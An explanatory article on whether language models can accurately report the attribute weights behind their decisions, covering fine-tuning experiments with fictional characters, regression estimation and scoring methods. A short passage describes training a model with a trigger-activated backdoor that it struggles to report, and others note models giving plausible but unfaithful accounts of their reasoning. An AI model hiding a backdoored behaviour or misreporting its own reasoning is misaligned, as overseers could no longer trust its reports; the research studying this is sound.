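# Can language models report the weights behind their own decisions?

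## Decision weights and what it means to report them

When a language model chooses between two options, some features of the options count for more than others. Researchers have begun to test whether models can correctly report how much each feature counted. In the usual example, from *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, choose between two condos on behalf of Macbeth. The model receives five figures for each condo, such as floor area and ceiling height, and answers A or B. In a separate conversation, it receives another pair of condos and is asked to rate how heavily it weighted each of the five features, from −100 to 100, without stating a choice. The experimenters can then compare these ratings with how the model actually chooses.

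A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Fine-tuning is further training on additional examples, after which, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, the model starts to mimic the patterns in them. The experimenters give the model fifty of Macbeth's choices, and it picks up his tastes, such as his dislike of high ceilings, without being told what they are. The context window is the text that the model can look back on while it produces an answer. Plunkett and colleagues always put the choice and the report in different windows, because a model that could reread its own choices could work out the weights from them, as any reader could.

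### Attribute weights

The word "weight" can be confusing here because it already has a technical meaning in the field. The glossary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the parameters that represent how strongly the nodes of a neural network connect to one another. An attribute weight is instead the importance of one feature of an option, such as the weight Macbeth puts on floor area or ceiling height.

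In these experiments the weights enter a simple sum. Each condo gets the score

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where each x is the condo's value on one feature, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight on that feature. The condo with the higher score wins. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that Macbeth's weight is +80 on floor area and +40 on ceiling height, and that the two condos are alike in everything else. Condo A has 200 more square feet, on a scale that spans 1,000, so it gains 0.2 × 80 = 16 points. Condo B has ceilings three feet higher, on a scale that spans six feet, and gains 0.5 × 40 = 20. Macbeth takes B, even though floor area matters more to him, because B's advantage in height is the larger one relative to its range. A negative weight means that less is better: at −60 on ceiling height, low ceilings count in a condo's favour.

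Researchers infer these weights from a series of choices rather than reading them off the network, much as an economist infers what shoppers care about from what they buy. Different procedures can produce the same choices and the same weights. For example, a buyer could add up a total for each condo and compare the totals, or find the difference on each feature and add up the differences. A correct report of +80 and +40 therefore doesn't show which steps the network went through. Plunkett and colleagues use the word "internal" for the processes that their models describe. Calling the weights internal means claiming that something between the input and the letter A or B makes floor area count about twice as much as ceiling height. That is a reasonable inference from choices that vary in a regular way with the features, but if the model's real procedure is not a weighted sum, the weights only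 approximate it.

Plunkett and colleagues distinguish four sets of attribute weights. They drew the *target weights* at random from −100 to +100 before training and used them to determine which condo Macbeth "should" choose in each training example. The training data never included the weights themselves. The *learned weights* are those the model uses after training, estimated from a new set of its choices. These can differ from the target weights. For example, a target of −60 on ceiling height might become a learned weight of −40 if the model keeps some of its original preference for high ceilings.

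The *reported weights* are the numbers the model gives when asked, and they should be compared with the learned weights. In the invented case, a model that reports −40 has described its own choices correctly, whereas −60 is the weight the experimenters meant to instill. Finally, the *native weights* are those that guide the model's decisions when nobody has instilled any. For instance, Plunkett and colleagues never trained their models to choose a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean, but the models will still choose one, and those choices imply weights too.

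Native weights are easy to guess. Most people want more space and less noise, and a model trained on a great deal of text by and about people may well guess correctly what it would favour without any self-knowledge. Random target weights prevent this, because Macbeth is as likely to want a cramped condo as a roomy one, and nothing in the model's pretraining text indicates which. GPT-4o's reported weights still correlated with its learned weights at r = 0.54, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match.

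### Three questions about a report

A model's report can match its behavior for more than one reason, so it helps to ask separately whether the report is accurate, whether an outsider could have given the same report, and whether it depends on the decision process it describes.

Accuracy is the easiest of these to check, and models' reports are often inaccurate. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. According to the account, Gemini had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan attribute this to mimicry, since the training text contains many people's descriptions of how they write and the model produces similar ones. A model could make up weights for a condo in the same way, but an experimenter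 can check those weights.

The question about outsiders concerns what philosophers call privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can know about without watching their own behaviour. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, describe a case without privileged access. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them and shows them the thermometer, and they correctly conclude that they have a fever. The conclusion is about their own body, but anyone else who saw the thermometer could have drawn it. A model's report on its condo weights might be like that. Somebody with fifty of its choices and a statistics package can also estimate the weights, and if the model does no better, asking it saves some work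 but reveals nothing that an outsider couldn't find out.

How strict this test is depends on what the outsider has to work with, and definitions differ on this. Song and colleagues give the outsider no more compute than the model. In *Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2026), the outsider is another model with equal resources for training and answering, plus access to the first model's inputs and outputs. In *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), the outsider is a stronger model that also has the first model's training data. Macbeth's training choices imply his target weights, so an outsider with those choices could in principle work the weights out. A correct report of them would therefore probably fail Binder and colleagues' test, but it might pass Song and colleagues' test if the model reaches the answer more reliably than an outsider could with the same compute.

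The remaining requirement is that the report depend on the process it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this grounding, meaning that if the internal state had been different, the description would have changed with it. Lindsey's example of an ungrounded report is a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model (the standard design for such networks). The description is true, but the model gives it because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, give a human example. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Someone who has read about this habit can correctly say "I'm probably doing that now" without having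 noticed anything going on in their own mind.

The same could hold for the condos. Fine-tuning might give the model its weights and also a separate stored fact that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. When asked about the weights, the model would recite that fact, and the process that picks condos would play no part in the answer. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing. The report would still be accurate, and it might even be better than an outsider's, since an outsider can't easily get at the stored fact. In the thermometer case, by contrast, the patient's answer does depend on the fever, through the reading, but it isn't privileged. An experiment that establishes either causal dependence or privilege therefore doesn't establish the other.

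### What counts as introspection

Plunkett and colleagues define "introspection" as the ability to give accurate information about one's own internal operations by accessing those operations. They note that people often use the word to mean conscious awareness, but they exclude that meaning, so a model could meet their definition without having any experience. Comșa and Shanahan write "internal states" where a philosopher would write "mental states", to avoid implying consciousness. Lindsey also does not address the question of subjective experience.

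Plunkett and colleagues also don't claim that their own models meet the definition. They use the terms "introspection prompts" and "introspection training" because the prompt tells the model to introspect, and they say they are agnostic about whether it does.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, use "introspection" only for reports that are both accurate and grounded, which is close to the definition above. (They call accuracy "faithfulness", a term that other authors use for whether an explanation reflects the underlying computation.) Lindsey also requires that the state influence the report within the network, not through text the model has already written, and that the model register the state as its own before putting it into words. Lindsey grants that this last condition is hard to demonstrate directly.

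| Authors | Must the report be accurate? | Must it be out of an outsider's reach? | Must it depend on the state or process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plunkett and colleagues | Yes | Not a separate condition | Yes |
| Binder and colleagues | Yes | Yes, even with the training data | Left open |
| Comșa and Shanahan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | Reliable, though not perfect | Yes, at equal or lower computing cost | Not a separate condition |
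| Li | Yes | Yes, with equal resources | Yes |
| Lindsey | Yes | No, but nobody should be able to infer it from the model's earlier output | Yes |
| Atkinson and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |

Some of the disagreement over whether language models introspect is disagreement over these columns. If a model writes some text and then judges from it how random its own word choices are, Comșa and Shanahan count that as a minimal case of introspection. Song and colleagues do not, because a second model could make the same judgement from the same text.

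### Why ask the model

Asking a model what drives its choices takes one prompt, and anybody can do it. Other methods take much more work. Researchers can run the model through hundreds of decisions and analyse the pattern, or they can try to trace the computation inside the network. Binder and colleagues point out that if models could introspect, people could simply ask them about their beliefs and goals.

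A model asked to report its decision weights will answer whether or not it has any information about them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out that models' explanations of their decisions are often plausible but may bear no relation to the computation that produced those decisions. A plausible wrong answer is arguably worse than no answer because it discourages further investigation.

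Accurate self-reports would be most useful where observing a model's behaviour works badly. In Li's example, a model diagnoses acid reflux, and it may have done so because of the symptoms or because the user suggested it. A single diagnosis looks the same either way, so an observer has to suspect the user's influence first and then test for it. Atkinson and colleagues add that self-reports could help when behaviour is too rare to observe reliably, or when output is too long or complicated for a person to follow.

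Plunkett and colleagues chose attribute weights because they are easy to measure from behaviour, which makes reports about them easy to check. For example, a researcher can estimate how much weight a model gives to ceiling height when choosing condos as Macbeth by having it make fifty choices. The hope is that an ability to report these weights, whether already present or trained, carries over to influences that nobody can measure. That probably depends on whether the reports draw on the decision process itself. Morris and Plunkett argue that a model's stored facts about itself are likely to fail in unfamiliar situations, because training cannot supply a fact for every situation in advance, whereas a report that draws on the process could in principle stay accurate as the process changes.

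## Recovering a model's weights from its choices and scoring its report

Researchers score a model's report against weights estimated from a batch of its choices. These estimates contain errors, so when a report and an estimate disagree, the report isn't necessarily wrong.

### From choices to weights

Since the option with the higher weighted sum wins, only the differences between the two options matter. For each feature i,

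d_i = (a_i − b_i) / (max_i − min_i),

where a_i and b_i are the values for options A and B, and max_i and min_i are the ends of the range that the feature covers in the experiment. A wins if w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅ is positive, and B wins if it is negative.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 on floor area, −40 on ceiling height, +10 on walkability, +60 on natural light and −20 on traffic noise. Subtracting condo B's values from condo A's gives differences of 0.5, 0.2, −0.4, −0.3 and 0.1, in the same order. Multiplying each difference by its weight gives 40, −8, −4, −18 and −2. These add up to 8, which is positive, so Macbeth chooses A. The margin is small because only floor area counts in A's favor.

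A weight covers the whole range of a feature. If the experimenters let ceiling heights vary over twelve feet instead of six, the same preference per foot would produce a weight twice as large. The prompt that Plunkett and colleagues use to ask for the weights shows two options but doesn't state the ranges, so the model must either have learned them in training or guess them.

Logistic regression works backwards from choices to weights. It assumes that the probability of choosing A is

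P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁d₁ + … + β₅d₅)),

so that a sum of zero means an even chance and a large positive sum means near certainty. It then looks for the values of β that fit the observed choices best. The term β₀ stands for a general lean towards A or B, whatever the features. Some researchers leave it out. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), which estimates how much weight models give to four values in clinical cases, omits it because the order of the options was random.

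Plunkett and colleagues fitted regressions of this kind to fifty choices per character, or a hundred when estimating native weights. Their regressions are Bayesian, so they start from a prior, which describes how plausible different values are before seeing the data. The prior for each weight was a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), which puts about 95% of the probability between −2 and 2. The regression also assumes that each feature counts in proportion to how much the options differ on it, that no feature changes the importance of another, and that the weights stay the same across choices.

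### Scoring the report

Suppose the regression has recovered Macbeth's weights exactly, and the model reports 60, −10, 30, 40 and 0. The usual score is the correlation r, which measures how closely two lists of numbers fit a straight-line relationship. Here r is about 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, even though the report is off by 22 points on average and gives traffic noise no weight.

The two scores differ because r is unaffected when somebody multiplies every reported number by the same positive constant, or adds the same constant to each. Two altered reports show the effect:

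| | Floor area | Ceiling height | Walkability | Natural light | Traffic noise | r | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from choices | 80 | −40 | 10 | 60 | −20 | | |
| Report | 60 | −10 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 0.97 | 22 |
| Same report, halved | 30 | −5 | 15 | 20 | 0 | 0.97 | 30 |
| True weights, halved, plus 40 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 70 | 30 | 1.00 | 31 |

Halving is mostly harmless, since anyone who followed the halved numbers would pick the same condos. Adding a constant can do more harm. The last report has a perfect correlation even though it gives positive weights to high ceilings and traffic noise, both of which Macbeth dislikes. Cosine similarity, a related score, is affected by shifting but not by rescaling, so it is lower for the last report (0.73) than for the first two (0.91).

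With only five features, r is also noisy for any single kind of decision. Two unrelated lists of five numbers will correlate at 0.5 or higher about one time in five. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable test on people. They used nine features per option and still consider the correlation for any one person noisy. They report absolute error as well as r. In one of their studies, on rental homes, the average correlation was 0.80 and the average error was 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1.

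Some researchers ask only for the most important feature. This is simpler to score, but it counts a model as fully wrong for naming the runner-up in a near-tie, which is a small mistake. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. They compared the answer with the attribute that contributed most to the choice according to a logistic regression. The two differed 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest together, and 11% of the time where they were furthest apart.

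### How large the weights are

Absolute error makes sense only if both sets of numbers are on the same scale, and choices alone don't determine that scale. Weights of 8, −4, 1, 6 and −2 produce the same choices as weights ten times as large. Enough choices will show that floor area counts twice as much as ceiling height, but not whether the weights are 8 and −4 or 80 and −40. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a program that fits choice models, says that the option with the largest utility, or total score, stays the largest regardless of how utility is scaled.

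Inconsistency in the choices usually gives the coefficients a definite size. If a chooser who took the better condo 99% of the time gets careless and takes it 60% of the time, the regression's large values of β shrink, although the relative importance of the features hasn't changed. The size of β therefore reflects the weights relative to the noise. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, notes that when the utilities are known exactly, no noise remains and the choices are completely determined.

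Plunkett and colleagues removed most of the noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0. The model then always gives its most probable answer. If those answers follow a weighted sum perfectly, an ordinary logistic regression has no best solution, because larger coefficients always fit the data better. Statisticians call this complete separation, and it happens with ordinary data too. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (2009) gives the example of a survey of the 1964 US presidential election in which all the African-American respondents supported the Democrats. The estimates for race, sex and income looked fine in other years but not in 1964.

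A prior solves the problem by making enormous coefficients implausible, but the estimate then depends largely on the prior. If a chooser considers a single feature and picks the better option in all fifty choices, with a difference of 0.3 each time, the most probable value of β is about 3.7 under a standard normal prior and about 15 under a prior ten times as wide. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) found the same dependence in a simulated dataset of thirty observations. The coefficient was smallest under a normal prior and extremely large under a Cauchy prior, which allows for occasional huge values.

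Researchers get around this by either discarding the weights' overall size or fixing it by convention. Plunkett and colleagues standardise both sets of weights before comparing them, so their r would be the same if a model consistently reported numbers a tenth as large, such as 8 and −4 instead of 80 and −40. Atkinson and colleagues rescale the estimated weights so that the largest is always 100. Economists often take the ratio of two weights, because the unknown scale cancels out. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates how many more Hong Kong dollars a model would pay for a hotel room that overlooks the harbour instead of the city. In an invented example, if the view adds 1.2 to a room's utility and each extra dollar subtracts 0.004, the view is worth 300 dollars.

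Setting the temperature to 0 also hides how strongly a model prefers an option. A model that gives A a 52% probability and one that gives it 98% both answer "A", so a near-tie looks like a firm preference. Atkinson and colleagues avoid this by fitting the regression to the probabilities the model assigns to the two letters, which lets them work with only 16 decisions per character. When a model's probabilities aren't available, researchers can ask the same question repeatedly. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* put each case to a model ten times at a temperature of 1 and used the proportion of answers for each option.

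### Noise and pooling

Noise in either measure lowers r, even for a model that knows its weights perfectly. A measure's reliability is its correlation with an independent repeat of itself, and the highest expected correlation between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the estimated weights have a reliability of 0.8 and the reports 0.9, the highest expected r is √0.72, or about 0.85, so an observed r of 0.75 would be only about 0.1 below the maximum.

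Noise in the estimated weights can severely limit how well any report could match them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) estimated how much individual people reward features of AI responses such as lists, headings and refusals. When the researchers split each person's conversations into random halves and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets correlated at only 0.02 on average. The reasons people gave were much steadier, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between halves. Even if the weights were estimated from all the conversations combined, the reports of a person with perfect self-knowledge could hardly correlate with them above 0.2, so a poor match is almost no evidence about whether people know what they reward.

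Plunkett and colleagues' estimates are much better than that, as one can work out from their own figures. GPT-4o's learned weights correlated with the target weights at 0.84. Random error in the estimates could only have lowered that number, so a perfectly steady and accurate report should be able to reach at least 0.84 as well. The actual reports reached 0.54. Correcting for error in the learned weights would raise this to 0.64 at most, and the rest of the gap must come from the reports, either because they are wrong or because they vary from one prompt to the next. (Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports per character to reduce the variation.)

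The correlation also depends on how the weights are grouped. Plunkett and colleagues pool all 500 weights, five for each of a hundred characters, into a single r. Atkinson and colleagues compute r for each character and average the results. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a model's weights on three good features of condos are 50, 60 and 70, and it reports 70, 60 and 50. Its weights on three costs of loans are −50, −60 and −70, and it reports −70, −60 and −50. Within each kind of decision, the report reverses the order of the weights, so r is −1. Pooling all six pairs gives an r of 0.96, because the report correctly gives condo features positive weights and loan costs negative ones.

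This is less of a worry with random target weights than with native weights, because random weights are mostly positive or mostly negative for a kind of decision only by chance. Pooling can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model reports its condo weights at full size and its loan weights at a fifth of their size, with every ratio correct, r is 1 within each kind of decision but only about 0.83 for the two together (assuming that both sets of weights average zero and are equally spread out). The prior can have a similar effect through the estimated weights, which come out smaller for characters whose choices the model makes less consistently.

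### Conjoint analysis and factorial designs

Market researchers have inferred weights from choices for decades, using a method called conjoint analysis. They show people products that vary on several attributes at once and work out how much each attribute contributes to the overall preference. According to *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026), respondents in the early version rated complete product descriptions. In the choice-based version, they pick one product from a small set, which is closer to the condo task.

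Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, used the choice-based version to test whether people know their own weights. Each participant chose one home from each of 14 sets of three. The homes varied on six attributes with five levels each, so the researchers had to estimate 30 utilities per person from 14 choices. This was possible only because they used hierarchical Bayes estimation, which fits all the participants together. The procedure starts with every utility at zero and proposes thousands of revisions, favouring those that make a person's choices more probable. Where a person's choices leave a utility uncertain, the sample average helps to estimate it. The final estimates are averages over the last 10,000 of 20,000 rounds.

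Cash and Oppenheimer turn the utilities into weights by comparing ranges:

importance of an attribute = 100 × (its highest utility − its lowest utility) / (sum of these ranges over all attributes).

Suppose someone's utilities for five home sizes, from smallest to largest, are −1, 0.5, 1, 0 and −0.5. The range is 2, and if the ranges of the other five attributes add up to 6, size has an importance of 25%. This person likes medium-sized homes best, which a single weight on size can't represent. If a language model preferred medium-height ceilings, Plunkett and colleagues' regression would give ceiling height a weight near zero, and the model would appear wrong if it reported caring about ceiling height. But importance has no sign, so two people with exactly opposite tastes in size would both get 25%.

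Hierarchical estimation probably also inflates the scores of some reports. It pulls each person's estimated weights towards the typical ones, so somebody who just states what most people want will look a little more self-aware than they are. This can't happen with Macbeth, because his weights are random and the regression doesn't use data from any group to estimate them.

Cash and Oppenheimer repeated the whole test a day or two later. The weights estimated from choices had a reliability of 0.47 and the stated weights 0.76, which would limit the correlation between them to about 0.60 even if people knew their weights perfectly. The observed correlation was 0.54. A low reliability can mean that the estimates are poor or that people chose differently on the second day. When the researchers simulated participants who kept their first-day preferences, the reliability of the estimated weights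 rose to 0.75, so most of the shortfall came from people's inconsistency. Using 0.75 in the formula raises the ceiling to about 0.75, so a correlation of 0.54 suggests less self-knowledge than it did with a ceiling of 0.60.

The repeat also made it possible to score reports without treating the estimated weights as the truth, by checking how well each set of weights predicted new choices. The estimated weights predicted 93% of the choices they came from but only 84% of the choices from the other day. People's stated weights predicted about 82% in both cases, so they did nearly as well as the estimated weights on new choices.

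All of these methods need attributes that vary independently. In real listings, large condos tend to cost more, so regression can assign weight to the wrong feature. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) gives an example with two pieces of information, the first of which the judge uses. The second has a correlation of 0.707 with the first but none with the judge's ratings. Regression gives the second piece a coefficient of −0.57, and would do so even if the judge had never seen it.

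A full factorial design avoids this by using every combination of the attribute values. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, built 10,800 artificial freelancer profiles this way and paired each with 16 job descriptions. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the chance of hiring for all 172,800 pairs on a ten-point scale, three times each. Because the attributes varied independently, the difference each one made to the average score is its causal effect on the rating. Too little experience lowered the score by 2.25 points, having no reputation on the platform by 1.2, and clearly unsuitable skills by 0.7. Names that suggested a woman or an Arab man made almost no difference on average.

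Ratings carry more information than choices, and they fix the scale of the weights, which come out in points. The weights still describe only the situation in which the researchers measured them. The model marked candidates down for asking either less or more than the advertised daily rate, so the study uses a separate coefficient for each rate. Some weights depended on other attributes. The model penalized candidates with Arabic names slightly less for a lack of experience and slightly more for a lack of reputation. When Hoffmann and colleagues had the model rank candidates side by side, skills and demographic characteristics counted for more than they had in the ratings. Betancourt warns about this kind of shift in general, since utilities can depend on the number and order of the options. Reports also need care, because a model that reports its weights without making a choice is doing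 a slightly different task from the one used to estimate them.

### What a good fit shows

Researchers can check whether a weighted sum suits a model's choices by predicting choices not used to estimate the weights. Freedman and Toni's regression predicted 80% of such choices correctly. Giving every attribute the same weight predicted 69%, and picking the option that was better on more attributes predicted 63%. Two more flexible statistical models, one of them close to a lookup table for every combination of differences, did no better than the weighted sum. The remaining errors come largely from the language models' own inconsistency, since two answers to the same problem agreed only 73% of the time when the layout or the random sampling changed.

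Good predictions are weaker evidence about the weights themselves. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a classic paper on human judgement, reports that a sum of test scores, grades and college selectivity, weighted equally rather than fitted to data, correlated at 0.48 with later faculty ratings of students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgement. If quite different weights can all predict well, a regression that predicts well hasn't necessarily found the right ones.

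Some choosers don't weigh attributes against each other. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes two well-known shortcuts. Tallying counts the attributes in favour of each option and ignores the size of the differences. Take-the-best goes through the attributes in order and stops at the first one on which the options differ. If condo A is far larger and condo B is very slightly better in four other respects, a tallying chooser takes B, while a weighted sum with equal weights would score A higher. Somebody who looks only at floor area does fit a weighted sum, with zero weight on everything else, but a regression on fifty choices will usually give the ignored features small weights, which wrongly suggest a trade-off.

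Morris and colleagues therefore fitted both the weighted sum and several shortcuts to each person's choices, and the weighted sum was the best description for only 40% of people. They argue that when none of the fitted models is right, the mismatch adds noise, so their figures understate people's accuracy. This is plausible if the mismatch is random, but less certain if it is systematic, because a language model could use a cruder rule while reporting the sensible trade-off that the regression imposes on its choices.

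Changing the options gives better evidence that the estimated weights matter. Freedman and Toni looked at 314 cases in which a model named one attribute as decisive and the regression identified another. Removing the attribute identified by the regression changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the attribute the model named. So the regression captured something about which inputs affect the choice, beyond summarizing past answers.

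A weighted sum that closely predicts a model's decisions still reveals little about how the model reaches them. In Gemini's hiring scores, a weighted sum accounted for 90% of the variation, and a random forest, a method that can pick up almost any pattern, accounted for 93%. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude only that the model behaves as if it applied a weighted sum. Hoffman took the same position on clinicians in 1960, calling the mental process in such a model "a set of intervening variables, nothing more". His title borrows the term "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where two crystals can have the same chemical composition but different internal structures.

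In Freedman and Toni's format, with four attributes rated low, medium or high, a weighted sum with weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 always picks the same option as take-the-best. This is because a one-level advantage on the first attribute is worth 27 points, while the largest possible disadvantage on the other three is 18 + 6 + 2 = 26. The weighted sum adds up four products, whereas take-the-best often stops after a single comparison. More choices in this format would not show which rule a network follows.

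## Experiments that instil random weights by fine-tuning

Plunkett and colleagues built on an earlier experiment about a simpler kind of self-report. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned language models on economic decisions in which the training answer was consistently the riskier option, or consistently the safer one. The examples never described the pattern, but the models could describe it afterwards. Lindsey gives an example in which a model is asked how it would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, and it answers "Risk-seeking".

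Betley and colleagues call this behavioural self-awareness, meaning that a model can describe its own policy without examples of it in the prompt. They found it with multiple-choice and open questions, and for other behaviours, such as steering a conversation so that the user says a certain word. Their models could also keep several personas apart and describe the behaviour they had learned for each. Plunkett and colleagues' design depends on this ability, because it gives one model a hundred characters with different tastes.

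### Reporting a liking for risk

Other groups have repeated the risk experiment on open models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) taught Google's Gemma-2-9B to take risks. They then asked it whether it preferred risk or safety, which way it thought its fine-tuning had pushed its choices between lotteries, and how risk-seeking it was on a scale from 0 to 100. All of its answers counted as self-aware, compared with 85% for a model that had learned to write insecure code. In the word game, the share was 66% when the target word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring". A guesser gets an either-or question right half the time, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The word game is arguably better evidence, because one of its questions offers ten words to choose from.

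These results took very little training. Bozoukov and colleagues trained only an adapter, a small set of numbers added to the otherwise unchanged network, in just one of its layers (the stages through which it processes text). In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) suggest why so little is enough. They produced both the risky choices and the matching self-description in Gemma 3 12B by adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. They hypothesise that the model already represents a general concept of risk from its earlier training, and that fine-tuning pushes it towards that concept. The words most similar to the vector for safe behaviour included "cautious", "lowering" and a Chinese word for "reduce".

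Lindsey takes this as a sign that such reports come at least partly from introspection. But a general push towards risk could also affect the choices and the self-description separately, without any introspection.

A model can also learn a behaviour without being able to report it. Betley and colleagues found some evidence that models can recognise that they have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only when it saw a trigger. The model learned to do so almost perfectly, but it was worse than the original model at reporting that it had a backdoor.

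Random attribute weights are harder for a model to report than a liking for risk. The model can't rely on a ready-made concept, because nothing in its earlier training corresponds to weighting floor area at +80 and ceiling height at −40. It also has to give five numbers instead of one word, and a different five for each character.

### How Experiment 1 worked

Plunkett and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate a hundred characters, then lightly edited the results by hand. Each character had its own kind of decision, based on five numerical features. For example, the fictional spy Jason Bourne chooses central vacuum systems by suction power, noise, dirt capacity, hose length and filtration efficiency. The experimenters drew all 500 target weights uniformly at random from −100 to 100.

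They then generated fifty pairs of options for each character and used the target weights to work out which option the character would choose. This gave 5,000 training examples, each with two lists of five figures and one letter, A or B. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini separately on these examples, with three passes through the set, and called this step preference training.

A single example reveals little about a character's weights. In one pair, vacuum A has 597 air watts of suction, a noise level of 68 decibels and a 45-foot hose, while vacuum B has 926 air watts, 65 decibels and a 31-foot hose. If Bourne chooses B, he may care about suction, dislike noise or even prefer a short hose. To choose well for him in new cases, the model has to combine dozens of such examples, which are scattered among thousands about other characters.

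The experiment uses two prompts, one for decisions and one for reports. Both begin by telling the model that its job is to make hypothetical decisions for different people or characters. The decision prompt asks it to imagine being the character and to answer only "A" or "B". The report prompt shows a pair of options in the same way, but asks how heavily the model believes it weighted each dimension while making its decision. The model must answer with only the five names and numbers.

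The report prompt is worded slightly oddly, since the model hasn't made any decision in that conversation. The model may or may not form a preference between the two options while producing the numbers, and its answer would look the same either way.

After preference training, Plunkett and colleagues compared each model's averaged reports with the learned weights estimated from its new choices.

### What the models reported

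Both models picked up the characters' tastes well and reported them moderately well:

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights and target weights | 0.84 (0.81 to 0.86) | 0.87 (0.85 to 0.89) |
| Reported weights and learned weights | 0.54 (0.47 to 0.60) | 0.50 (0.43 to 0.56) |
| Original model's reports and the trained model's learned weights | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.08) |

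The ranges are approximate 95% intervals from the standard formula for a correlation across 500 pairs of numbers. The formula treats the 500 weights as independent, but the five reports for one character probably aren't, so the real uncertainty is likely somewhat larger. Even so, 0.54 and 0.50 are far from zero, and the difference between them is small enough to be due to chance.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of numbers have in common. For GPT-4o this is 0.54², or about 29%, and for GPT-4o-mini it is 25%. If both sets of numbers were spread around zero roughly in a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that the reported direction of a weight would be right about 68% of the time. A report from GPT-4o that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, for example, would have about a two in three chance of being right, compared with one in two for a coin toss. Across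 500 weights, that is far too often to be luck, but any single report is not very reliable.

### What the controls rule out

A model could produce reports like these without any knowledge of its own decisions, and the experiment controls for several ways this could happen.

The target weights are random so that a model can't guess them from common sense. To check this, Plunkett and colleagues asked the models for their weights before any preference training and compared the answers with the weights the models later learned. The correlations were close to zero.

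The original GPT-4o's correlation of 0.10 may still be above chance. Preference training didn't completely remove the model's original preferences, so its learned weights probably lean slightly towards common sense, and common-sense reports will match them slightly. This match could contribute at most about 0.10 to the trained model's correlation of 0.54, even if its reports contained everything in the original model's reports.

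The model also could not have copied the weights from the training examples, which contain only options and letters. Preference training included no examples of reports either, so the model had to turn what it had learned from the letters into numbers on a scale that none of the examples used.

Finally, the model might look back at its choices and infer the weights from them. Separate context windows prevent this. The model also can't write out trial decisions first to see what it would pick, because its answer may contain only five names and numbers.

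In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are sceptical of claims that language models introspect, but they consider this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. They contrast it with experiments in which a model has to predict labels that researchers have derived from its internal activity. They re-examined two of those experiments and found that simple classifiers given only the input did about as well as the model, so the model may have been relying on the input too. A classifier given only Bourne's report prompt would fail, because the figures for two vacuum cleaners contain no information about his preferences.

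Singh and colleagues also point out that, even with the controls, a correct report of the weights doesn't show that the model can monitor any one decision as it happens, because the weights are lasting traits that it shows across many choices. They add that the controls don't rule out causal bypassing through a stored description of the preferences.

### Where learned and target weights differ

The controls don't rule out that the model draws on its training examples, which it can no longer see, when it reports its weights. Fine-tuning may have left the network with a usable summary of Macbeth's fifty choices. That summary would describe the target weights, because they determined every training answer. A report based on how the model chooses now would instead follow the learned weights.

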